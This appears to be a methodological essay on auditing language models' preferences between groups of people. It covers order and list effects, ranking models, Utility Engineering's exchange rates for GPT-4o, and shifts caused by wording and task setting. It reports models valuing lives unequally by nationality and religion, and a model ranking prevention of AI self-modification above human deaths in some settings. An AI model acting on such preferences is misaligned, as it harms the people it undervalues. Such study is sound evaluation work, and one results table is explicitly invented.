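1. Write about 50 versions of the question, such as different emergencies. If the audit covers many groups, test the pairs behind the main conclusions and a few others chosen at random.

2. Ask each version with the pair alone, then with an unrelated option ("10 people from Peru"), a near-duplicate label ("10 Italians") and a dominated option ("8 people from Italy"). The unrelated option should be about as popular as the near-duplicate, so that random picks affect both lists equally. Repeat the last two with Japanese versions.

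3. Use each order equally often, which means two orders for a pair and six for a list of three. Start a new conversation for every call. Sun and colleagues raised the share of premium choices from 49% to 74% just by changing the examples that came before the question.

4. Run the whole set twice with the same settings.

For each version and run, the auditor calculates L = ln((J + 0.5)/(I + 0.5)), where J and I are the numbers of answers for Japan and Italy. The shift D is the average L from the two runs with the third option, minus the average from the two runs without it. The noise correction becomes

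y = D² − (n₂² + n₃²)/4

The divisor is four instead of two because D uses the average of two runs, which halves the noise variance. The auditor then averages D and y over the 50 versions.

The next table gives invented results for 24,000 calls, 60 for each combination of version, list and run. The model picks Japan about 60% of the time when the pair is shown alone. A positive shift is a shift towards Japan.

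| Added option | Average D² | Noise correction | RMS shift (nats) | Average shift, with 90% interval | Japan's share against Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people from Peru | 0.089 | 0.085 | 0.06 | +0.01 (−0.06 to +0.08) | 60% |
| 10 Italians | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.40 | +0.30 (+0.21 to +0.39) | 67% |
| 8 people from Italy | 0.110 | 0.070 | 0.20 | −0.12 (−0.19 to −0.05) | 57% |

For the near-duplicate, the average squared difference between runs is 0.14 for the pair and 0.22 for the list of three. The correction is (0.14 + 0.22)/4 = 0.09, which leaves 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, whose square root is 0.40 nats. The correction matters most for Peru, where the RMS shift would otherwise be 0.30 nats, nearly all of it noise.

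A reasonable threshold is 0.10 nats, a margin that Rajput and colleagues used in several of their tests. A shift of that size turns an even split into 52.5% to 47.5%. If the 90% interval for the average shift extends beyond ±0.10 for any added option, the auditor should state the result only for the list used. This threshold is a convention. An auditor who claims only that a model has a very strong preference could justify a wider one if they set it before seeing the results.

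In the example, Peru passes and the two Italian options fail. The auditor can report that the model chose Japan over Italy by about 3 to 2 when those were the only options, and still preferred Japan on the three longer lists. The auditor can't present 3 to 2 as the model's general rate of preference.

The average shift can hide changes in opposite directions. The RMS shift would reveal them, but it needs many more calls to measure precisely. With the numbers above, the true value for Peru could plausibly be as high as 0.2 nats. For open-weight models, the auditor can avoid sampling noise by reading the probabilities directly. When a model nearly always picks the same option, the log-odds depend on a handful of answers. The auditor can then follow Rajput and colleagues by making a separate preliminary run, measuring the shift only on versions where both options get at least 5%, and reporting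 how many versions this excludes.

If an audit already shows the model all its groups in one list, auditors can run the test in reverse by removing one group at a time. An audit of eleven countries would need eleven shorter lists, and the same threshold would apply to the odds between the remaining groups.

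## Turning choices into rankings and exchange rates

An auditor can avoid most list effects by showing the model only two groups at a time. But the auditor still has to combine the answers into one score per group, and that score depends on which other groups are in the pool. Adding a third group can reverse the order of two others, even if the model answers every question comparing those two as before.

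Suppose an auditor asks a model to choose between countries A, B and C in pairs, and asks about each pair equally often. The model picks A over B in 55% of answers, A over C in 60%, and B over C in 80%. The two simplest scoring methods rank B first, even though the model picks A more often than not against either of the others.

### Average win rate

A country's average win rate is the mean of its win rates against each of the others.

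| Country | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average with C in the pool | Average without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 57.5% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 80% | 62.5% | 45% |
| C | 40% | 20% | – | 30% | – |

B comes first because it beats C by a much wider margin than A does. If the auditor removes C, only the contest between A and B remains, and A comes first. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every rival one to one. The average win rate corresponds to the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. Voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that the Condorcet winner can lose a Borda count.

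The more countries like C there are in the pool, the less the result between A and B affects their averages. With eight such countries, B would average 76.1% and A only 59.4%. But if the auditor instead added one country to the original three, which A beats 80% of the time and B beats 60% of the time, A would average 65% and B 61.7%. Anyone who knew the pairwise results in advance could therefore choose a pool that ranks either country above the other.

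### Bradley-Terry strength

Win rates are also misleading when countries face different opponents, since a country that meets only unpopular ones will look popular. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each item a strength s, such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

This is Luce's rule for two options, with v = exp(s). The auditor chooses the strengths that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With these strengths, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. So if the auditor has asked about every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the items in the same order as their average win rates.

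In the example, if C's strength is set at 0, A's is 0.78 and B's is 0.92.

| Contest | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 46.5% |
| A beats C | 60% | 68.5% |
| B beats C | 80% | 71.5% |

A's two win rates add up to 115 points in both columns, and B's add up to 125. But the fit is off by 8.5 points on every individual contest, and it has B beating A. Without C, the fitted strengths would differ by ln(55/45) = 0.20 in A's favour.

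The fit is poor because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each item a single strength, so the odds must multiply across pairs. The odds of A over B are 1.22 to 1 and those of B over C are 4 to 1, so A should beat C by 4.9 to 1, or 83% of the time, but the model picks A over C only 60% of the time. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results, and the best-fitting strengths depend on which items are in the pool. If the answers did follow the formula, adding C would change the order of A and B only through sampling noise. An auditor can therefore judge how much the choice of pool might affect the main conclusions by comparing the fitted and observed probabilities for the pairs behind them.

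### Thurstonian utility

A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, treats an item's utility as something that varies from one answer to the next. Each item has a mean μ and a variance σ², and

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An item with a large variance gets results fairly close to 50% against everyone, as A does in the example. Suppose B and C both have a standard deviation of 1, and A's can be larger.

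1. A win rate of 80% corresponds to z = 0.8416, so μ_B − μ_C = 0.8416 × √2 = 1.190.
2. Win rates of 55% and 60% correspond to z = 0.12566 and z = 0.25335. If t = √(σ_A² + 1), then μ_A − μ_B = 0.12566t and μ_A − μ_C = 0.25335t.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives μ_B − μ_C = 0.12769t. This must equal 1.190, so t = 9.32 and σ_A = 9.27.
4. With C's mean at 0, B's is 1.19 and A's is 0.25335 × 9.32 = 2.36.

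A now ranks first even with C in the pool, and the fit reproduces all three percentages exactly. The exact match is weak evidence that the model describes the answers correctly, because the auditor had three free parameters to match three numbers. If the auditor requires all three variances to be equal, B ranks first again. A's lead over B is also small relative to A's standard deviation, which is nearly eight times the gap between their means.

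If a Thurstonian model fits every contest exactly, it ranks the winner of each contest above the loser, whatever else is in the pool. An exact fit is rarely possible for a long list. The model has two parameters per item, but shifting or stretching the whole scale makes no difference, which leaves 2n − 2 free parameters for n items. With eleven countries, the model has 20 free parameters to fit 55 pairs. When the fit is inexact, the pool can affect the order here too.

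An auditor making a claim about two particular groups should report how often the model chose each over the other, and use the scores only for an overview of the whole list.

### The AI Values Dashboard

The Center for AI Safety uses Bradley-Terry scores for its dashboard. In June 2026, the dashboard showed results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 on three boards, which ranked prominent people, companies and countries. The people board also included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November, the Center had added boards for sports and Pokémon.

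| Board | What the model has to choose |
|---|---|
| People | The one it would "work for and support"; whose growing influence it would more welcome; whom it trusts more "to do the right thing"; "Who do you care about more?" |
| Companies | The one it would "work for and support"; whose growing influence it would more welcome; which it trusts more "to be a force for good in the world" |
| Countries | Whose growing influence it would more welcome; which it trusts more "to be a force for good in the world" |

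These questions can have different answers. A model might choose a sick child over a judge when asked which it cares about more, but choose the judge when asked which it trusts more to do the right thing. The data files list each person's rank on each question, so readers can check whether a high overall rank depends on one wording.

The Center for AI Safety turns off the models' reasoning mode but has them write a brief reason before they choose, whereas *Utility Engineering* asked for only a single letter. Differences between the dashboard and the earlier results could therefore come from the response format as well as the newer models.

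The software converts each strength to the Elo scale, familiar from chess:

Elo = 1500 + 400 × strength / ln(10)

If the average strength is zero, country B in the example scores 1561, A scores 1537 and C scores 1402. Without C, A scores 1517 and B scores 1483. Leading by 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a contest.

Each pair gets only two replies, one in each order, so a country can win 2–0, draw 1–1 or lose 0–2, and a single pair can't show a preference of 55%. Precision depends on the number of opponents. On a board of 50 countries, each country would get 98 answers per question. If those answers were independent and the countries closely matched, each score would have a standard error of about 35 points, roughly equal to A's lead over B once C is removed. A country's small lead over the next one on the board is therefore poor evidence that the model prefers it.

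The Center drops refusals and unreadable replies before fitting the scores. This is reasonable if refusals are rare and unrelated to the groups, but it can make a model that usually refuses appear to have a strong preference. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions about country X and picks X in 8 of the other 10. Dropping the refusals gives X a win rate of 80%, while counting each refusal as half a win gives 53%. The Center's published file for each pair labels both refusals and choices that changed with the order as "tie", but it also lists the winner in each order, so anyone can separate the two and recalculate the scores.

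The site also invites visitors to propose new groups for the dashboard. Creating a new board doesn't affect existing scores, because the Center fits each board separately, but adding an entry to an existing board changes the fit for everything already on it. A supporter of country B could suggest several countries that B beats easily, and B might overtake A without any change in the model's existing answers. The Center decides what to add, and I see no sign that anyone has tried this. It could easily remove the doubt by publishing the scores for the old list next to those for the new one.

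The data files have "exchange_rates" in their names, but the dashboard doesn't give exchange rates in numbers of lives. None of its questions includes a quantity, so the answers can show which country a model prefers but not how many people from one country it would trade for a given number from another.

### How *Utility Engineering* calculates exchange rates

To estimate an exchange rate, the auditor has to vary the quantities. In the country experiment, each outcome was that a certain number of people from one country were saved from terminal illness. The pool also included outcomes in which the model received a sum of money to use as it liked. Mazeika explained in an online discussion that these served as a "measuring stick" to sharpen the estimates, but made little difference because the models ranked nearly all of them below saving lives.

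*Utility Engineering* collects 20 answers for each pair it tests, ten in each order, at a temperature of 1. Asking about every pair would be expensive. The main set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, and the researchers tested 8,965 of them, or about 7%. An algorithm chooses the pairs in stages:

1. It begins with random pairs, arranged so that every outcome appears in two of them, and fits a first Thurstonian model.
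2. It then looks for untested pairs whose fitted means are close together (the closest 10%) and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons (the lowest 20%).
3. It picks up to 500 of these at random, relaxing the limits or adding random pairs if there are too few.
4. It refits the model with the new answers and repeats the process until it has used up its budget.

This is a sensible way to find exchange rates, because an exchange rate is a point of indifference and most of the algorithm's questions fall near such points. But a model is most likely to answer by position when it is nearly indifferent, so the results depend heavily on averaging over both orders. The limits are percentages of all the candidate pairs, so adding a country to the pool can also change which questions the model gets about the others.

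The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o's answers ranked the outcomes in the main set consistently, but it doesn't show that the fitted distances between outcomes are accurate.

The next step is to fit a curve for each country or other good X:

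U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of lives, b_X is the utility of one life, and a_X is the slope. Under this curve, each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The researchers drop any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. For the rest, setting two utilities equal gives the number of X lives worth the same as N_Y lives from Y:

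N_X = exp((a_Y ln(N_Y) + b_Y − b_X) / a_X)

They calculate the rate in both directions and combine the two, so that if one X is worth two Y, one Y is worth half an X. They then give one good, the pivot, a value of 1, and the chart shows the value of every other good relative to it.

### The results for GPT-4o

GPT-4o's choices imply an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, with Japan as the reference country. Applied to religion, the same method ranked Muslims first, followed by atheists, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and Christians, with roughly ten Christian lives equal to one atheist life.

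Several other ratios are in circulation, and they don't all describe the same result. Arctotherium's rate of twenty American lives to one Nigerian life restates the finding in the country chart, with Nigeria as the reference point. The overview in the first version of *Utility Engineering*, from February 2025, gives two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania, although neither country is in the chart. A diagram in the later version equates one American life with five Norwegian ones. If all these figures described GPT-4o, one Nigerian life would equal 20 American, 100 Norwegian and 50 Tanzanian lives. Such a large gap between two African countries is hard to believe, so the Norwegian figure in the diagram is probably an illustration. The ratio of ten to one for Japan and the United States is the safest to quote, since the researchers state it alongside the chart.

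Even that number is approximate. A reader who reran the code with the original question got an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. The rate fell to about 1.7 when the reader reworded the options to state who would die. A rate of 6.2 implies about twelve American lives to one Nigerian life, instead of twenty. The reader took the choice probabilities from the model's internal scores instead of counting answers, which may explain part of the difference. Mazeika reported that the team's repeat runs gave nearly identical rates.

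A rate of ten means that the fitted model assigns equal utility to ten Americans and one Japanese person, not that GPT-4o chose Japan ten times as often. The probability of choosing one Japanese person over one American depends on the slope and the variances, which the exchange rate leaves out, so the same rate could describe a strong preference or a weak one. Suppose both countries have a slope of 0.3, so that a rate of ten corresponds to a utility gap of 0.3 × ln(10) = 0.69. If each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of choosing the Japanese person is 84%. If the standard deviation is 2, it is only 60%.

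Comparing exchange rates between models is also a problem because, as *Utility Engineering* acknowledges, each model judges outcomes against its own assumptions about the present world. A model that treated cancer as already cured would put little value on news of a cure. The researchers found little distortion from this in practice, but they didn't give the models a common baseline.

### When the quantity and the pivot matter

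If two groups have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b_B − b_A)/a) for any number of lives. Changing the pivot then multiplies every value by the same factor. If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives.

Suppose group A has a = 1 and b = 0, and group B has a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. One B life has a utility of 0.5, the same as exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 A lives. One hundred B lives have a utility of 0.8 × ln(100) + 0.5 ≈ 4.184, the same as exp(4.184) ≈ 66 A lives.

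| B lives | Equal number of A lives | A lives per B life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 66 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 414 | 0.41 |

The direction flips at about 12 lives. An auditor would conclude that the model favours B if they reported the first row and A if they reported the third, although both rows describe the same two curves.

The exchange rate also depends on which group the calculation starts from. Starting from one A life, which has a utility of 0, the formula gives 0.54 B lives, so one B life equals 1.87 A lives instead of 1.65. Using the geometric mean of the two rates, 1.76, makes the rates reciprocal. But it only averages over quantities close to one life, so it can't show the reversal at 12.

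The pivot can even change which of two other groups seems more valuable. With the same A and B, suppose that one life from group C has a utility of 1 and one from group D has a utility of 3.

| Pivot | Equal number of A lives | Equal number of B lives | Group with the more valuable lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One C life | 2.7 | 1.9 | B |
| One D life | 20.1 | 22.8 | A |

A more valuable pivot moves the comparison to larger quantities, where A has the advantage, so the choice of pivot can change the order of the groups. This is a worse problem than the one in the hiring examples, where a new baseline could change which groups passed a test but never their order.

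Flat curves produce the most extreme rates because the formula divides by the slope before taking the exponential. An error of 0.1 in b changes the rate by a factor of 1.1 if the slope is 1, but by 1.65 if the slope is 0.2. The first version of *Utility Engineering* charts how GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of named people, such as Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, and one value is labeled 6.4 × 10²¹. A utility gap of 2 and a slope of 0.04 would produce a rate of about that size. Such a number mostly shows that extra wellbeing for that person barely changed the model's answers, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a real exchange rate.

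An auditor should therefore publish a and b for every group, along with the rate at several quantities the model was asked about. If the order of two groups changes within that range, the auditor can report where it changes but shouldn't give a single rate.

### Objections to fitting the curve in two stages

The reader who reran the code objected that the method estimates each outcome's utility separately before it fits any curve. The Thurstonian stage doesn't require $800,000 to rank above $600,000, and it sometimes gave the smaller sum the higher utility. When the reader asked the model directly about such pairs, it chose the larger sum, so the errors probably came from the fit. These errors can also distort the utilities of other outcomes. If the fit puts $10 above $10,000, it will tend to overrate the outcomes compared with $10 and underrate those compared with $10,000.

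The reader suggested building the logarithmic curve into the first stage. With eleven countries and seven quantities for each, the two-stage method estimates 77 means before fitting any curves, while a one-stage method would set all the means with only 22 curve parameters. A more cautious method would assume only that more of a good thing is better, after checking that the model's answers to a sample of questions fit this assumption.

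Mazeika replied that the model fits the choices much better when the utilities aren't forced to follow a logarithmic curve, and that this lets the researchers test the curve instead of assuming it. The utilities turned out to follow the curve closely, except for some goods, which the team excluded. He added that a one-stage model would still need a separate variance for every outcome, which would be clumsy.

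Mazeika's reply is a good defence of the first stage as a test of whether the curve is right, but a weaker defence of the exchange rates, because a curve can fit well by the team's standard and still give an inaccurate rate. A mean squared error of 0.05 means that the curve typically misses by about 0.22. A miss of that size changes the rate by a factor of 1.25 if the slope is 1, and by a factor of 2.1 if the slope is 0.3. Excluding poor fits also removes groups from the comparison set after the auditor has seen the data, so the auditor should list the excluded groups and their errors.

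The two methods use the same answers, so an auditor can run both and compare the rates. Refitting the scores with each country left out in turn also requires no new answers, and it shows how much the rates depend on the pool. The most direct check needs a few more questions. If the fitted rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life, the auditor can ask the model to choose between those two outcomes, in both orders. If the model picks each outcome about half the time across both orders, that supports the rate, unless the model is just choosing by position. If it picks the ten Americans nine times out of ten, the fitted rate is wrong for that question, however well the curves fit the rest of the data.

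## Varying the answer options, the wording and the setting

An exchange rate that closely fits a model's answers to one form of a question can be wrong for another form. GPT-4o's published rates all come from a forced choice between two outcomes, in one wording, with no surrounding task. Researchers have since changed each of these features, and the measured preference has shrunk, shifted or disappeared.

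### Offering a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare one life from one country with one life from another and rate its preference on a five-point scale, with strong preferences at the ends and "no preference" at the midpoint. They asked about all 55 pairs of the eleven countries three times in each order, and GPT-4o chose the midpoint in all 330 answers. When they removed the midpoint, leaving "somewhat prefer" as the mildest answer, GPT-4o rated some countries above others, as it had for Mazeika and colleagues.

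Khan and colleagues present this as a case study in how an evaluator could manipulate a result, and they conclude that the ranking is mostly a product of the format. Their experiment confirms that a forced choice produces a ranking, but it doesn't test the ten-to-one ratio because they averaged ratings instead of fitting exchange rates.

A neutral answer can also hide a leaning, since a model could learn to say that all people have equal worth without learning to act on it. Some evidence suggests that neutral answers depend on how sensitive the topic is. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o-mini to compare countries on hundreds of qualities and told it, "You have to pick one." In about 16% of the comparisons, the model refused or its choice changed with the order of the countries. This happened most often on questions about stupidity, ugliness or laziness, and least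 often on questions about safety or political stability. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback taught the model to avoid the offensive comparisons. That's plausible, but they counted refusals and changed choices together, and the model might have no consistent answer to which country has lazier people.

Mazeika defended forced choices in the online discussion of *Utility Engineering*. Behavioural economists use them routinely, and an indifferent model that always answers "A" still scores 50% when each pair is shown in both orders, so indifference alone can't produce a ranking. This is a good argument that the four-point ranking reflects a real lean in GPT-4o's answers, but it doesn't show that the lean is strong enough to matter. A model that would choose a coin flip if offered one might still pick Japan over the United States 80% of the time when that option is removed.

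Comparing unequal numbers of lives would help to separate these readings. An impartial model should choose "no preference" between one life and another, but should choose to save two American lives over one Japanese life. The table shows what each reading predicts if the auditor allows "no preference" throughout.

| Lives on offer | The model values lives equally, and the forced ranking only breaks ties | The model values one Japanese life at ten American lives and answers accordingly | The model says "no preference" whenever nationalities differ |
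|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Japanese or 1 American | No preference | Japanese | No preference |
| 1 Japanese or 2 Americans | Americans | Japanese | No preference |
| 1 Japanese or 10 Americans | Americans | No preference | No preference |
| 1 Japanese or 100 Americans | Americans | Americans | No preference |
| 1 American or 2 Americans | 2 Americans | 2 Americans | 2 Americans |

The 330 neutral answers are evidence against the middle reading, since they include every one-for-one choice between Japan and the United States. The second row would help distinguish between the other two readings. If GPT-4o chose the two Americans, its neutral answers would be decent evidence that it values the lives equally. If it still chose the neutral option, it would be following a rule about the topic, and the auditor would have to look for a group preference in matched cases instead. The last row checks whether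 the model uses the neutral option only when it should.

An auditor can also attach a consequence to the neutral answer, such as "a coin decides who is saved". A model that picks the coin has chosen equal chances, which is more informative than declining to choose.

Even the layout of a scale can change a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion-survey questions and either reversed the scale or asked for an option's full text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human answers. In an audit that compares models with national opinion, renumbering the answers could therefore move a model further than the distance between a typical country and the average across countries.

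### Judging side by side or one at a time

The same team tested whether models judge two applications differently when they see both at once. For each of six cultural dimensions, the team picked 100 cover letters for technology jobs, and GPT-4o rewrote each letter in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then rated their preference between the two versions on a five-point scale. In another setup, the models rated each version alone, and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other. The researchers also varied whether the model had to give reasons first, and whether the prompt told it to act as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant.

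The table gives the effect of each change on the ratings. A dagger marks effects with p < 0.01.

| Cultural dimension | Side by side or one at a time | With or without reasons | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.178 | 0.293† |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168† | 0.487† | 0.064 |
| Long-term or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.770† | 0.367† |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076† | 0.283† | 0.088 |
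| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.106 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102† | 0.298 | 0.338† |

Seeing the letters together changed the ratings significantly on three of the six dimensions. Side-by-side ratings were more spread out than separate ratings, which clustered around the neutral point.

The effect sizes are harder to interpret than the daggers marking significance. The published formula for the first two columns multiplies each condition's average by its share of all the ratings before subtracting. If two conditions both averaged 0.6 but one supplied 80% of the ratings, the formula would give 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36 instead of zero. This might explain why an effect of 0.298 isn't significant in one column while 0.076 is in another. The significance tests avoid this problem because they shuffle the ratings without changing the group sizes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that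 the format can change a model's ratings, but poor evidence of how much. It also varied the tone of the letters, not the race or nationality of the applicants.

Rounding is one reason why the two formats could disagree. Suppose a model would rate one letter 3.8 out of 5 and another 4.2. If it rates them separately in whole numbers, both get a 4 and the preference disappears. Comparing them side by side lets it mark the second as somewhat better. A scale from 0 to 100 would reduce this problem.

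Showing candidates side by side may hide a model's group preferences. When two CVs differ only in the names, the purpose of the test is obvious, and a model may tie them for that reason. This may be why Vohra and Ravikiran found only ties when they showed models four such candidates together, while Gao and colleagues found gaps in some models when they showed one candidate at a time. The two studies used different models and cases, so the format may not be the cause, but an auditor could check by running the same cases in both formats.

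To draw a conclusion about a particular product, the auditor should use the same format as the product. For example, the auditor should present applications one at a time if the tool scores them as they arrive, and side by side if it ranks a shortlist.

### Stating who dies

The original nationality question presented its options as "observations about the state of the world". Each option described some people from one country being saved, but not what would happen to the people in the other option.

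The reader who reran the code changed the wording so that each option also stated who would die. For example, if option A saved 600 Christians, it also stated that 500 Muslims would die, and option B stated the reverse. The reader then repeated the whole fitting procedure for GPT-4o with both wordings. The second and fourth rows below are derived from the reader's published values.

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
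|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Christian lives per Muslim life | 9.4 | 1.8 |

The groups in the table stayed in the same order, but the preferences became much weaker. The new wording removed about 71% of the gap between Japanese and American lives and 81% of the gap between atheist and Christian lives, measured on a logarithmic scale where a rate of 1 counts as zero. The reader doubted that the method, given its noise, could distinguish a rate of 1.4 from 1.

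The reader thought GPT-4o may have treated the original options as two pieces of news rather than as a decision about whom to save. The value of news depends on what it implies about the world. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so hearing that doctors saved a Nigerian from it is plainly good. Hearing the same about someone who caught malaria in the United States is more worrying, because it could mean an outbreak. Someone who valued both lives equally could still prefer the first piece of news.

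Mazeika replied that the team had intended the options as news relative to an assumed baseline. A wording that spells out the deaths, he said, describes different states of the world and so needn't give the same utilities. He also argued that the malaria example doesn't carry over, because people die of terminal illness everywhere. The team had tried adding "who would otherwise die" to the options, and the rates barely changed. He thought this version made it clear enough that only one group would survive. The reader asked why, in that case, spelling out the deaths had shrunk the gaps so much, and Mazeika didn't address the question in his next reply.

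Terminal illness is a much weaker clue about the world than malaria, so the news reading probably can't explain a rate of six to one by itself. But if the rate describes how GPT-4o values news, it is misleading to call it the value of a life, which is how most people who repeated the figure understood it.

Neither of them raised another possible explanation. In the original wording, each option names one group, so any positive or negative association with the word "American" affects only the American option. In the new wording, both options name both groups, so much of that association cancels out. An auditor could test this by describing the emergency first: "Ten people from Japan and ten from Italy have the same fatal illness, and there is medicine for ten." The options would then be "treat the people from Japan" and "treat the people from Italy". This makes the stakes clear while each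 option still names only one group. If the gap stays small, clarity was the cause, but if it returns, the associations are a better explanation.

Reasoning has a similar effect to the new wording. Mazeika compared answers given without reasoning to fast thinking in people, and answers given with it to slow thinking. He also accepted that a model doesn't have a single utility function. An auditor can't assume that the reasoned answer is more genuine, because reasoning can also bring in the norm that people should be treated equally. But the reasoned answer is the relevant one if the deployed model reasons before it acts.

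The discussion also showed that GPT-4o-mini's preference could change even when the prompt didn't. The reader sent it the same prompt several times, asking it to choose between saving a life and receiving $30. The model's internal scores favoured the money by about 60% to 40% in some runs and the life by about 90% to 10% in others. It tended to stay with one split for a while before switching. Mazeika's team hadn't seen this behaviour. An auditor who runs one wording in the morning and another in the afternoon could mistake such a switch for an effect of wording. Mixing the two wordings at random within each session prevents this.

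### Moving the question into a task

Another commenter warned that the phrase "willing to trade" ten American lives for one Japanese life sounds like a prediction about behaviour. It suggests that GPT-4o would advise that trade in a war, weight charities by the same ratio or, if it ran a company, accept ten times as many deaths among American employees as among Japanese ones. Answers to a question asked without context are little evidence for any of these, and an auditor would have to test the model in each situation to find out.

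Mazeika replied that giving a model a different persona changed its utilities, as the team expected, but that the utilities stayed very stable when measured at various points in long programming transcripts. This shows that unrelated text before the question has little effect on the utilities. In real use, the choice is more often part of the task, as when a user asks for an article that must favour one side.

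In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) added such tasks to two kinds of question that earlier audits had asked without a task. They used five settings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog (vlog) script, and a neutral setting with no task. They named the task in a line before the question and, in another line after the options, instructed the model to reason within it. The model could then write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, before choosing A or B. Five models made over 1.2 million choices in total.

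### The 197-country audit

Kerche and colleagues asked the first kind of question. Between March and May 2025, they sent GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The questions compared 197 countries and territories, as well as states, cities and neighbourhoods in a few countries, on 311 qualities, including business climate and bread. Ranking the countries on one quality took 38,612 questions because every pair appeared in both orders. For each pair, a country gained a point if the model picked it in both orders, lost a point if the model picked the other country both times, and otherwise scored zero.

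Rich countries tended to do well. On the question of where people are smarter, every high-income country was in the top group, while most African countries were at the bottom. The researchers conclude that bias towards wealthy and Western places is intrinsic to generative AI. Their public summary, the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), reports that richer, well-documented regions repeatedly rank well in ChatGPT's answers.

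Their checks show that the results are repeatable under the same conditions. Asking the same question again gave the same answer 97% of the time, and on the question of which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly, the larger GPT-4o made a different choice in only 3% of cases. But a model can consistently favor one answer in one setting and the opposite answer in another. The researchers acknowledge that forcing a choice suppresses nuance and that they used only English.

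Trhlik and colleagues reduced this audit to 15 countries and six questions. Four were subjective: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, have more objective answers. For each model and question, they compared every pair of settings, which gives 60 comparisons per model. The last column below comes from their second experiment, on exchange rates.

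| Model | Country comparisons with a significant shift, of 60 | Largest exchange rate across settings divided by the smallest (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 3.68 |

Of the 300 country comparisons, 111 (37%) shifted, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The rate was 40% for subjective questions and 31% for objective ones. The test compares how often each country beat each other country in the two settings, pooled across all 105 pairs, and uses only choices that stayed the same when the order changed. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out when pooled, so 37% may be an underestimate.

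To check whether other changes would have had the same effect as the setting, the team varied the phrasing and the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B. Paraphrasing produced a significant shift in 3 of 30 comparisons and temperature in 8 of 150, compared with 22 of 60 for the setting. Thirty comparisons are not many, but the difference is large enough to be convincing for this model. The small effect of paraphrasing doesn't contradict the large effect of stating who dies, because the paraphrases kept the meaning of the question, while the reader's wording removed an ambiguity about what the model was choosing.

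The setting also changed how the models ranked the Global North, the richer industrialised countries, against the Global South. Across the settings, the gap between the two blocs' average ranks varied by 1.9 places in a list of 15 on the subjective questions, but by only 0.4 on the objective ones. All five models were more favourable to the North in the neutral setting, and to the South when writing a vlog, than they were on average across the settings. On the subjective questions, Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the South overall.

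This last result is weaker evidence against Kerche and colleagues than it looks. The later study didn't test GPT-4o-mini, and its comparison set probably favors the South. The countries at the bottom of the original rankings included Chad, Brunei and the Marshall Islands, which rarely appear in English-language text. The later study's shorter list represents the South with countries like Brazil, India, Nigeria and Peru, and its questions cover vibes and culture but not intelligence. The shifts between settings don't have these weaknesses, because the model, the countries and the questions stayed the same.

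It's less clear what the shifts mean. The vlog task requires the model to speak as the user, so it may be predicting what a vlogger would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. The distinction matters for claims about a model's values, but much less to a newspaper that uses the model to draft articles, because its readers will see the same text either way.

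### Exchange rates in different settings

The second experiment used 50 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, such as averting one death in each of seven regions, receiving sums of money, saving animals and preventing the model's own shutdown. The team asked about every pair 20 times in each setting and fitted a separate Thurstonian model to the answers from each setting.

The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. Outcomes like nuclear war inflate this figure, because models rank them near the bottom whatever they are writing. Among outcomes about human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and for Qwen it fell to 0.42 between the two least similar settings. About 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting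 a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a vlog and for none in the other three settings.

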